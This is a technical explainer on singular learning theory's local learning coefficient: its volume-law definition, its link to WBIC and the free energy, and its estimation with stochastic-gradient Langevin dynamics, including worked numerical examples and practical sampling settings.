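# Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient with Stochastic-Gradient Langevin Dynamics

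## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the shape of a model's loss function around one setting of its parameters. It measures how fast the set of nearby settings with almost as low a loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions, most prominently neural networks. Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model and its data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to a single trained network and proposed estimating it with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is roughly ordinary training with extra noise. Researchers now track these estimates during training because jumps in them tend to coincide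 with changes in what a network has learned.

### Loss and minima

Take a model with d parameters, w = (w₁, …, w_d), which assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each output y given an input x. The training loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(y|x, w) over n training examples. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the true distribution that the examples came from. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in deep learning, both fit this form. We can compute L_n from the dataset, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) is a property of L, which we can't compute for real data.

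A parameter w* is a local minimum of L if no parameter in some ball around it has a lower loss. The gradient is zero there, so the shape of the loss near w* is described first by the Hessian, the d×d matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along d perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. If at least one is zero, the minimum is degenerate, and along some direction the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic or does not rise at all.

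Minima in neural networks are usually degenerate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one cause. When a column of one weight matrix is all zeros, the entries of the matching row in the preceding matrix can take any value without changing the output. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) note that the Hessians of real networks have many zero eigenvalues, often a majority.

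### The volume law

Choose a ball around w* small enough that nothing inside it has a lower loss than w*. For a tolerance δ > 0, let V(δ) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than δ. If the loss is analytic (it equals its own Taylor series near every point), then as δ goes to zero

V(δ) ≈ c·δ^λ·(−log δ)^(m−1)

for some positive constant c, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m between 1 and d. Lau and colleagues define the exponent λ, or λ(w*) in full, as the local learning coefficient and m(w*) as the local multiplicity. Algebraic geometers had the same exponent already, under the name real log canonical threshold (RLCT).

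When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and multiplying the tolerance by a multiplies the volume by a^λ. Halving the tolerance therefore halves the volume if λ = 1, but leaves 84 percent of it if λ = 1/4. So a small coefficient means that a larger region near the minimum stays within tolerance, at least once δ is small. In terms of information, specifying that region inside the ball takes −log₂ of the fraction of the ball it fills, so each halving of the tolerance adds λ bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, apply this to rounding a network's weights. By their heuristic argument, keeping the loss within δ takes about (λ/d)·log₂(1/δ) bits per weight.

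Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two loss functions of two parameters. The first is w₁² + w₂². The points with loss below δ form a disc of radius √δ and area πδ, so λ = 1, m = 1 and c = π.

Their second loss, w₁²w₂⁴, is zero along both axes, so its minima form a cross. Take the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1 as the neighbourhood of the origin (a ball would change only the constant). The condition w₁²w₂⁴ < δ amounts to |w₁| < √δ/w₂². In the positive quadrant, as long as w₂ is below δ^(1/4), the right-hand side exceeds 1 and every w₁ qualifies, which contributes an area of δ^(1/4). Above that value the permitted strip narrows, and integrating √δ/w₂² from δ^(1/4) up to 1 adds δ^(1/4) − √δ. Over all four quadrants,

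V(δ) = 8δ^(1/4) − 4√δ.

The first term dominates as δ shrinks, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the bowl's disc has an area of about 3×10⁻⁸, while the thickened cross has an area of 0.08, in a square of area 4.

The second term also affects measurements of the exponent at a finite tolerance. The slope of log V against log δ is 0.237 at δ = 10⁻⁴ and 0.249 at δ = 10⁻⁸, and it reaches 1/4 only in the limit as δ goes to 0.

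A very small network can produce this loss. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) considers a network with one input and one hidden neuron that computes b·(ax)^r, with r at least 2. If r = 2 and the function to be learned is zero everywhere, the squared error is proportional to b²a⁴, which is the cross again. Graziani finds λ = 1/(2r) for the zero target and λ = 1/2 for every nonzero target that the network can represent in the interior of its parameter range. The architecture and number of parameters are the same in both cases, so the difference in λ comes from the data.

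The logarithm appears when directions tie for the smallest exponent. For w₁²w₂², the same integration gives V(δ) = 2√δ·log(1/δ) + 4√δ, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, states that for any product of powers w₁^k₁ ⋯ w_d^k_d, the exponent is the smallest of the fractions 1/k_j and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it. Logarithms can also arise less obviously. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, analyze a loss whose minima form a circle, where a single point without ordinary curvature across the circle is enough to put a logarithm into the volume.

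### Ordinary minima and the Hessian

At an ordinary minimum the exponent is always d/2. Let u₁, …, u_d be coordinates along the Hessian's eigenvectors, with eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d. Close to w*, the loss exceeds its minimum by about ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_d·u_d²), so the points within tolerance δ fill an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2δ/h_i). Each of the d half-axes is proportional to δ^(1/2), so the volume is proportional to δ^(d/2).

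The curvatures affect only the constant. Wang and Zhu use the formula c = (2π)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1)·√det H), where Γ is the gamma function and det H is the determinant of the Hessian, the product of its eigenvalues. For w₁² + w₂², the determinant is 4 and the formula recovers c = π. A sharp bowl and a wide one with the same number of parameters have the same λ but different determinants.

At a degenerate minimum the Hessian's determinant is zero, so the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite volume. A common fix is to add a small constant to the zero eigenvalues, but Hoogland and van Wingerden object that this merely replaces an infinite volume with a very large one. Where the second-order terms vanish, the higher-order terms determine the volume, and the Hessian contains no information about them. For example, the losses w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of all zeros at the origin,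 but their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4.

The Hessian still gives a lower bound on λ. If its rank (the number of nonzero eigenvalues) is r, then λ is at least r/2. It is also at most d/2, where d is the number of parameters. The lower bound is exact when the loss is quadratic in r directions and perfectly flat in the others. In the two-parameter example that Urdshals and colleagues call minimally singular, one parameter has no effect and λ = 1/2. In a large network with many zero eigenvalues, the two bounds can be very far apart, so they don't narrow down λ much.

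### Local and global coefficients

Watanabe's original coefficient is global, meaning it is the exponent in the same law when the volume covers the entire parameter space and w* is a global minimum. Lin shows that it equals the smallest of the local exponents over all the global minima, because for tiny δ the region with the smallest exponent contributes most of the volume. Lin considers finding where that smallest value occurs a difficult problem in itself.

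On the cross, minima with identical loss can have different local coefficients. Near (0, ½), the factor w₂⁴ is roughly constant, so the loss behaves like a multiple of w₁² and λ = 1/2. Near (½, 0), the loss behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4. The global coefficient is 1/4.

The exponent depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A ball of radius 1 around (0, ½) includes part of the more degenerate axis, so the volume of the low-loss region inside it shrinks with exponent 1/4. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) define the estimator with the requirement that no other parameter in the neighbourhood with the same loss has a smaller coefficient than w*. Any ball around (0, ½) with radius below ½ meets this requirement.

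The local coefficient is the relevant one for a trained network because training ends at one point, which need not be a global minimum, and the most degenerate solution may lie where training never reaches. The local coefficient also keeps the link to Bayesian statistics that makes estimation possible, since λ(w*) multiplies log n in the free energy of the region around w*.

### Changes of coordinates

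The same network can be described by different parameters, and a measure of its complexity should not depend on which are used. Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near w*, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so the new V(δ) lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, and the exponent and the power of the logarithm stay the same. The volume at a particular tolerance and the Hessian determinant do change. For example, measuring w₁ in units ten times as large multiplies the Hessian determinant of w₁² + w₂² by 100 but leaves λ at 1.

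The inverse must also be smooth, and an example that Lau and colleagues give for a different purpose shows why. Their regression model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁ and the coefficient is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂, the squared error grows like w¹⁶, and the coefficient is 1/16, so by this measure the lookup table is simpler. Using v = w⁸ as the parameter would give 1/2 at both ends, but w is not a smooth function of v at zero, so the theorem does not apply. The coefficient λ describes how precisely this model's parameters must be set to produce a function. Whether low values also go with functions that are simple in some wider sense is an open question for neural networks.

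### Why exact values are rare

The only known general way to compute λ exactly is to find a resolution of singularities, a change of variables that turns the loss near each minimum into a product of powers of the coordinates, like the cross above. In the new coordinates, the loss looks like u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the change of variables multiplies small volumes by a factor that behaves like u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d. λ is the smallest of the fractions (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a resolution always exists for analytic functions, but finding one can be hard. Lin remarked in 2010 that programs for computing resolutions existed but that the statistical problems were too big for them.

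Progress since then has been narrow. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) still call the explicit computation "notoriously difficult and generally impractical". They present the first algorithm that gives the exact local exponent for any polynomial in two variables, which covers models with two parameters. Other exact values come from separate analyses of particular families, including certain mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks and deep linear networks (stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them). Graziani adds exact values for some networks whose activation functions are powers. At well-behaved parameters of these networks, λ is half the difference between the parameter count and the dimension of the network's symmetries.

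For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on the coefficient at the singular points of the set of optimal parameters, where an earlier formula did not directly apply. For large transformers, Urdshals and colleagues state that theory does not give its true value.

Measuring the volume by brute force is also impractical. At an ordinary minimum with just 100 parameters, tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, so random points in the larger region would in practice never land in the smaller one. An estimator can use only the parameter that training reached, the n training examples, and the gradient of the training loss, which software can compute at any w from the whole dataset or, with far less computation, from a small random batch.

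## Turning the coefficient into an average loss

The usual estimator of the local learning coefficient is

λ̂ = nβ·(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

Here E is an average over parameters w drawn at random near w*, with lower-loss parameters more likely. The inverse temperature β > 0 sets how strongly the loss influences the draw. So we perturb the trained network at random, measure how much its training loss rises on average, and multiply by nβ.

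This formula doesn't mention volume, but a few lines of calculus connect it to the volume law. The formula originally came from Bayesian model selection. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), an early version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, derives the formula this way. That derivation is longer, but it also provides the usual choice of β and the existing proofs.

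### From volumes to averages

Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) be the excess loss. Draw w from the neighbourhood of w* with a probability density proportional to exp(−tK(w)) for some t > 0. The larger t is, the closer the draws stay to the minimum loss. The normalizing constant of this density is

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−tK(w)) dw,

and differentiating its logarithm produces the average excess loss:

−d/dt log Z(t) = ∫ K(w)·exp(−tK(w)) dw / Z(t) = E[K].

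If the volume law holds with m = 1, then V(δ) ≈ cδ^λ, and the parameters with excess loss between δ and δ + dδ fill a volume of about cλδ^(λ−1)dδ. Weighting this by exp(−tδ) and integrating over δ gives Z(t) ≈ cΓ(λ + 1)·t^(−λ), so log Z(t) is approximately a constant minus λ log t. Differentiating with respect to t and changing the sign gives E[K] ≈ λ/t. This removes the constant c, which contains the curvatures. Multiplying the average excess loss by t then recovers λ.

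The same calculation shows that tK approximately follows a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal λ. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) builds an estimator on the variance instead of the mean. In physical terms, if K is an energy and 1/t a temperature, the mean energy is λ times the temperature, so λ is a heat capacity. Lau and colleagues credit this observation to LaMont and Wiggins.

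For K = w^(2k) on the whole line, the relation is exact at every t. Substituting u = t^(1/(2k))·w removes t from the exponent and gives Z(t) = t^(−1/(2k))·Z(1). So t·E[K] = 1/(2k), which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A boundary makes the relation approximate, but the error shrinks quickly as t grows. If K = w² and w must stay between −1 and 1, t·E[K] is only 0.25 at t = 1, because the interval excludes losses above 1. By t = 10 it is within 0.0001 of 1/2.

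The two-parameter examples from the previous section converge more slowly. For the cross w₁²w₂⁴ on its square, t·E[K] at t = 10⁴ and t = 10⁸ matches the slopes of the volume curve at δ = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ to three decimals, so t works like an inverse tolerance. For w₁²w₂², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the values at the same t are 0.41 and 0.45. A multiplicity above 1 lowers t·E[K] by roughly (m − 1)/log t, and this error is still noticeable at t far larger than most datasets allow.

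We get the estimator by replacing K(w) with L_n(w) − L_n(w*), which we can compute, and setting t = nβ. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000. A coefficient of 1,000 then corresponds to an average rise in the loss of 0.014.

### The free energy and WBIC

Bayesian model selection compares models by their free energy,

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w))·φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density. A low free energy means that the model, averaged over its prior, gives the data a high probability. For models with ordinary minima, Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of 1978 approximates F_n by nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2)·log n, where ŵ is the parameter that fits the training data best. Singular models need a different formula. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives it as

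F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1)·log log n + R_n,

where w* is a global minimum of L and R_n is a random term that does not grow with n. The λ log n term comes from the integral we have already met. At t = n, Z(n) is about a constant times n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n plus a constant.

Lau and colleagues restrict the integral to a ball around a local minimum w*. The same expansion holds there with λ(w*) and m(w*), provided that w* is at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the ball with the same loss. The first term rewards a good fit and the second rewards degeneracy, so a lower coefficient is evidence that the posterior prefers a region only when the losses are equal. Dropping the smaller terms and solving for the coefficient gives an idealized estimator:

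λ(w*) ≈ (F_n(ball) − nL_n(w*)) / log n.

F_n is hard to estimate directly from posterior samples because it is the logarithm of an integral over a region, while samples give averages. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) approximates F_n with a single, suitably chosen average.

Multiplying nL_n by β inside the integral gives a free energy F(β). F(0) = 0, because the prior integrates to 1, and F(1) is the free energy we want. The derivative of F at β is E_β[nL_n(w)], the average of nL_n under the tempered posterior, whose density is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nβL_n(w)). So F(1) is the integral of these averages from β = 0 to β = 1. We could sample at many temperatures and add up the results, but Watanabe describes the computation this needs as "huge". By the mean value theorem, though, the average at some β* between 0 and 1 equals the whole integral. This β* is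 unique because the average keeps falling as β rises.

To find β*, Watanabe proves that when β = β₀/log n for a fixed β₀ > 0,

E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w*) + λ/β + smaller terms.

This agrees with the first two terms of the free energy when 1/β = log n. Since λ cancels from that equation, β = 1/log n works for every model that meets the theorem's conditions. WBIC is the average of nL_n at this temperature. The proof is in effect a rigorous version of the earlier calculation that includes the noise in the training loss. It uses a resolution of singularities and then evaluates the resulting integrals with gamma functions, where λ appears as the ratio Γ(λ + 1)/Γ(λ).

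Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer of H units. The data had 6 inputs, 6 outputs, 500 examples and a true rank of 3. WBIC selected H = 3 in all 100 datasets. Watanabe also estimated λ by comparing the average loss at two temperatures, which doesn't require knowing L_n(w*). The estimates averaged 13.44 at H = 3, where the exact value is 13.5, and 16.53 at H = 6, where it is 17 and the multiplicity is 2. Watanabe attributes the shortfalls to the smaller terms in the expansion. The model had at most 72 parameters, and the draws came from a Metropolis sampler with a long burn-in, so this tests the asymptotic formula under much easier conditions than those in a large network.

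Replacing the free energy with WBIC in the idealized estimator gives (E_β[nL_n(w)] − nL_n(w*))/log n, which equals λ̂ because β = 1/log n.

### What the usable version gives up

Lau and colleagues needed four replacements to make the idealized estimator computable for a neural network. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) follows the same procedure for networks that solve differential equations.

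**A Gaussian tether for the ball.** A ball has a hard wall, which is awkward for a sampler that moves along gradients. Lau and colleagues instead weight each parameter by exp(−(γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²), so the samples come from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

In the sampler, the Gaussian adds a pull towards w* that grows with distance. Because the Gaussian is positive everywhere, the samples can still reach a lower minimum or a more degenerate one. The pull also changes the average loss by an amount that depends on γ.

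WBIC matches the free energy in its two leading terms but is less accurate in the rest. It has a random fluctuation of order √(log n), which the free energy lacks and which shrinks slowly relative to λ log n. The fluctuation vanishes at ordinary minima. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, finds that WBIC also tends to overestimate the log marginal likelihood, which is minus the free energy. Correcting for this reduced the bias in experiments on both regular and singular models. An error in the free energy affects the estimate of λ only after being divided by log n.

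The estimator replaces the exact average over the tempered posterior with an average over a finite run of SGLD. The draws depend on one another, the gradients come from minibatches, and the finite step size changes the distribution that SGLD samples from. Watanabe's theorem assumes the exact average, so it does not cover the resulting errors.

The theory evaluates L_n at w*, a minimum of the population loss. We don't know w*, so in practice we use ŵ, the parameter found by training to reduce L_n on these same examples. If ŵ minimizes L_n in a neighborhood containing w*, then L_n(ŵ) is at most L_n(w*), and subtracting L_n(ŵ) instead of L_n(w*) raises the estimate by nβ·(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ)).

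At an ordinary minimum, replacing L_n(w*) with L_n(ŵ) makes the estimate more accurate. The gap n·(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ)) averages about d/2 if the model can represent the true distribution. The samples also spread out around ŵ rather than w*, so their losses are lower by the same amount. Subtracting L_n(ŵ) therefore gives d/2 to leading order, while subtracting L_n(w*) would give about (d/2)·(1 − 1/log n) on average. Watanabe warns that the gap can be much larger than d/2 in singular models, and advises against the replacement there. The gap does not grow with n and is divided by log n, so its effect on λ̂ disappears in the limit, but slowly, since log n is only about 14 at a million examples.

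The replacement has a practical advantage. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* notes that the estimate is positive when the chosen parameter is a local minimum of L_n. This requires the samples to stay where L_n is no lower than at that minimum. The Gaussian tether makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

### What is proved

Hitchcock and Hoogland restate Watanabe's result for the local estimator. The result concerns an open neighbourhood of w* whose closure is compact (closed and bounded), in which w* has the lowest loss and no parameter with the same loss has a smaller coefficient. It assumes exact samples from the tempered posterior restricted to that neighbourhood, with β = β₀/log n for any fixed β₀ > 0. Under these assumptions and the technical conditions of singular learning theory, λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average over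 random datasets tends to λ(w*) as n grows.

The condition most likely to fail is relatively finite variance. Write f(x, w) for the logarithm of p(x|w*)/p(x|w), where x stands for a whole example. Its mean over the true distribution is the excess loss K(w). The condition requires a constant c > 0 such that

E[f(x, w)] ≥ c·E[f(x, w)²].

The condition means that when a parameter is nearly as good as w* on average, its predictions must also be nearly the same on individual examples. Otherwise the noise in the training loss can be much larger than the excess loss we are trying to measure. For example, a model of a fair coin might allow only two values, 0.4 and 0.6, for the probability of heads. Both have the same population loss, so the left side is zero when we compare them. But they assign different probabilities to the outcome of every toss, so the right side is positive for any c, and the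 condition fails.

The condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, as when researchers generate the labels with a network of the same architecture. It also holds at ordinary minima. Watanabe says it generally fails when a model is singular and cannot represent the truth, which is probably the case for a neural network trained on real text or images. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. They also note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the estimator may still work where the condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

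The Gaussian tether leaves a second gap in the theory. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy of the tethered problem has an expansion with some coefficient λ̃, and that WBIC computed with the tether has the same two leading terms, so the estimator targets λ̃. They conjecture that λ̃ equals λ(w*) under certain conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

The cross shows that some condition on γ is necessary. Suppose we tether the samples to (0, ½), where λ = 1/2, with a fixed γ and let n grow. The Gaussian gives the other, more degenerate axis a small weight that does not depend on n. The contribution from near (0, ½) shrinks like (nβ)^(−1/2), but the contribution from the other axis shrinks only like (nβ)^(−1/4), so the other axis eventually dominates and λ̃ = 1/4. With γ = 100, though, the two contributions would not be equal until nβ reached about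 10²¹. At any realistic dataset size, the estimate would reflect the point we chose, even though the limit is wrong. A useful theorem would probably have to let γ depend on n, or describe the estimate at finite n.

Lau and colleagues' empirical findings all support the conjecture. Hitchcock and Hoogland also use the Gaussian tether in their benchmark on deep linear networks, and they acknowledge that their accurate estimates lie outside the theorem's setting. They think a central question in explaining why the method works is what determines the region a sampler effectively explores.

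### Likeness to PAC-Bayes flatness measures

Perturbing a network and measuring the rise in its loss is an older idea than the local learning coefficient. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the expected loss on new data for parameters drawn at random from a chosen distribution q. It has inspired measures of flatness of the form

E_q[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*),

where q is usually a Gaussian centred on w* with the same variance σ² in every direction. Apart from the factor nβ, Lau and colleagues note, λ̂ is a measure of this kind with a particular choice of q, namely the tethered posterior.

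That choice changes what the number measures. For small σ, Gaussian noise raises the average loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. At an ordinary minimum, doubling every curvature doubles this increase but leaves λ at d/2. The tempered posterior there is also roughly Gaussian, but if the tether is weak, its variance along a direction with curvature h is 1/(nβh). Flatter directions therefore get larger perturbations, and each direction adds ½h·1/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 per direction, whatever the curvature.

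At a degenerate minimum the posterior is no longer Gaussian. For the loss w⁴ the Hessian's trace is zero, and Gaussian noise raises the average loss by 3σ⁴, which depends entirely on our choice of σ. Sampling from the density proportional to exp(−tw⁴) and multiplying the average loss by t gives 1/4 at every t. Lau and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on the standard Gaussian choice for singular models. PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid with a Gaussian q, and independent Gaussian draws are far easier to produce than posterior samples. But the flatness measure, unlike λ, depends on the choice of coordinates. In a network with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged but generally changes the trace of the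 Hessian.

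## Drawing the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics

The estimator needs the average loss over draws from the tethered posterior. Nobody knows how to draw independent samples from this density for a neural network. Instead we use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which builds a chain of parameter vectors by making a small random change to each one to get the next. We choose the rule for these changes so that, in the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability under this density.

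In a network with millions of parameters, random changes nearly always raise the loss, so standard MCMC makes little progress. *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* explains that using the gradient lets the chain move freely along flat directions and pushes it back down when it climbs a steep one.

### Langevin dynamics

We want to sample from a density proportional to exp(−U(w)), where U(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖². Langevin dynamics, which physicists use to describe a particle in a warm fluid, treats w as the particle's position. The particle drifts downhill with velocity −½∇U(w), which keeps it from wandering off, while random kicks in every direction keep it from settling at a minimum.

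To see where a large crowd of such particles ends up, take a single parameter and let p(w) be the density of the crowd. The drift carries particles past the point w at a rate of −½U′(w)p(w). The kicks carry them from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate of −½p′(w) if their variance is 1 per unit of time. The crowd stops changing when these two flows cancel, which requires

p′(w) = −U′(w)·p(w).

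The solution is a constant times exp(−U(w)), which is the density we want. If we follow one particle for long enough, the fraction of time it spends in each region matches the region's probability under this density, so we can average along a single chain.

A computer has to move in finite steps. With step size ε, the rule becomes

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)·∇U(w_t) + η_t,

where η_t is Gaussian noise with variance ε in each coordinate. The two scales have to match. Suppose U = ½kw², for which the correct variance of the samples is 1/k. Each step multiplies w by 1 − εk/2 and adds variance ε, so the long-run variance v satisfies v = (1 − εk/2)²·v + ε. This gives v = 1/(k·(1 − εk/4)), which tends to 1/k as ε shrinks. If a program mistakenly used noise of variance 2ε with the same gradient step, v would double, and so would the estimated coefficient.

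At any finite ε the variance is slightly too large. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes this error by accepting or rejecting each step with a probability that depends on U at the start and end of the step. But computing U takes a pass through the whole dataset at every step, as does computing the exact gradient.

### Minibatches

In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Welling and Teh (2011) replaced the full gradient with the gradient on a small random batch, scaled up to the size of the dataset, and dropped the accept-or-reject test. The random choice of batch adds a second source of noise. If V is the variance of the scaled-up gradient, the batch noise adds variance (ε/2)²·V per step, while the injected noise adds variance ε. Halving ε halves the injected variance but quarters the batch variance, so the injected noise dominates when steps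 are small enough.

Welling and Teh let the step size shrink towards zero during the run. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the chain can still travel any distance, while their squares must have a finite sum. They argue that the samples converge to the posterior under this schedule. They tested the method on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, using one point per step and 10,000 passes through the data. The samples reproduced both peaks of the posterior accurately.

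LLC estimators normally keep ε fixed, because a chain with shrinking steps explores more and more slowly. With ε fixed, the errors from the finite step size and the batch noise never disappear. Assuming an ordinary minimum, Welling and Teh estimate that a chain with a suitable step size needs roughly one pass through the dataset to cross the posterior, or 2,000 steps for a million examples in batches of 500.

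Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the original LLC papers, was at first very pessimistic about sampling in large networks. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet doubts that anyone will ever model the posterior of a large network accurately. Murfet thinks it may still be possible to estimate the coefficient, because it may depend only on robust features of the posterior, which a crude sampler can pick up.

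### The update and the algorithm

Written out for the tethered density, the SGLD update is

w_{t+1} = w_t + (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w* − w_t)] + η_t,

where L_m is the average loss on the current batch of m examples. The first term in the brackets lowers the loss on that batch. Its factor is nβ, where Welling and Teh have n, because we are sampling the tempered posterior. The second term is the pull of the Gaussian tether.

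Lau and colleagues give the whole procedure as pseudocode:

1. Set β = 1/log n and start at w = w*.
2. Draw a random batch of m examples and record its loss at the current w.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss, draw the Gaussian noise and update w.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of iterations.
5. Average the recorded losses and multiply by n, which gives an estimate of WBIC.
6. Compute nL_n(w*) on the whole dataset, subtract it and divide by log n.

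The last two steps compute λ̂ in its WBIC form.

The pseudocode averages every recorded loss, including the first, which is computed at w*. Early losses are too low because the chain has not yet spread out from w*, so Lau and colleagues separately recommend discarding them as burn-in. In their experiments on deep linear networks and ResNet18, an image classifier, they kept only the last 10 percent of each chain.

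*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports estimates averaged over all the steps of each chain, including a nominal burn-in of 100 to 150 steps before the 60 saved draws. For the full model, ε = 5×10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.1, so the tether removes a fraction εγ/2 = 2.5×10⁻⁷ of the displacement per step, which is negligible over 210 steps. How far these chains travel along flat directions therefore depends on the length of the run, and the estimates are better suited to comparisons at identical settings than to use as absolute coefficients.

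### One step in numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter, with L_n(w) = ½w² and w* = 0, so the true coefficient is 1/2. Let nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁴. Suppose the chain is at w = 0.05, where the exact gradient is 0.05 but the current batch gives 0.06.

The data term is then −1,000 × 0.06 = −60 and the tether adds 100 × (0 − 0.05) = −5. Multiplying the sum by ε/2 gives a move of −0.00325. The noise has a standard deviation of √ε = 0.01, and suppose this draw is +0.007. The new parameter is

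0.05 − 0.00325 + 0.007 = 0.05375.

The noise outweighed the gradient, and the full-data loss rose from 0.00125 to 0.00144. Steps like this keep the chain from settling at the minimum.

If we ignore batch noise, the variance formula above with k = nβ + γ = 1,100 gives a long-run estimate of 0.467. The tether alone would lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.455, and the finite step raises it slightly to 0.467.

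Successive samples are also very similar, since each step removes only 5.5 percent of the displacement. As a result, 1,000 consecutive samples from this chain estimate the average loss about as precisely as 57 independent samples would, with a standard error of about 0.09.

High dimension helps here because, as we saw earlier, nβ times the excess loss has mean and variance both close to λ. If λ is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32, so even a single independent draw would usually be within a few percent of the right answer. The harder problem in a large network is getting the chain to spread through the region.

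### Reusing the forward pass

The estimator uses L_n(w_t), the loss on all n examples, at every sampled w_t. Computing it each time would bring back most of the computation that minibatches avoid. But the software already computes the batch loss L_m(w_t) to get the gradient, so Lau and colleagues record that instead. If each batch is a fresh random draw, L_m(w_t) is an unbiased estimate of L_n(w_t), because w_t does not depend on the batch.

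This saving makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, the batches contain 500 examples and nβ is 72,000. Multiplying by nβ turns the random error in one batch loss into an error of about 3,200 in the estimate. Averaging over 5,000 independent batches reduces it to about 46, which is acceptable if the coefficient is 1,000 but not if it is 50.

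In practice, Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and cut it into consecutive batches. Each pass uses every example once, so the differences between easy and hard batches largely cancel. After the first pass, the batch losses are no longer exactly unbiased, because the chain has already taken steps on the same batches.

### Several chains and their cost

Researchers usually run several chains from the same w* with different random noise, then average their estimates. The spread between chains indicates how much the estimate depends on chance. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives typical settings of 4 to 8 chains, each with 100 to 500 burn-in steps and 200 to 1,000 draws. It also recommends reporting the effective number of independent samples, which matters more than the raw number of draws.

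Agreement between chains is limited evidence that an estimate is right, because they all start at w* and will agree on an estimate that is too low if none has had time to spread out. The two chains in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* also use the same batches in the same order, so the difference between their estimates leaves out the variation from choosing different data.

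One SGLD step takes roughly as much compute as one ordinary training step with the same batch size. The total compute depends on how often we estimate the coefficient. For a two-layer transformer with 3.3 million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 draws at the end of training, or 4,000 draws after 50,000 training steps. In one set of ResNet18 experiments, they instead estimated the coefficient every 1,000 training steps, using chains of 3,000 steps and batches four times as large as in training. Each estimate therefore processed 12 times as many examples as the training between two estimates. Separate chains can run in parallel.

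### Software and conventions

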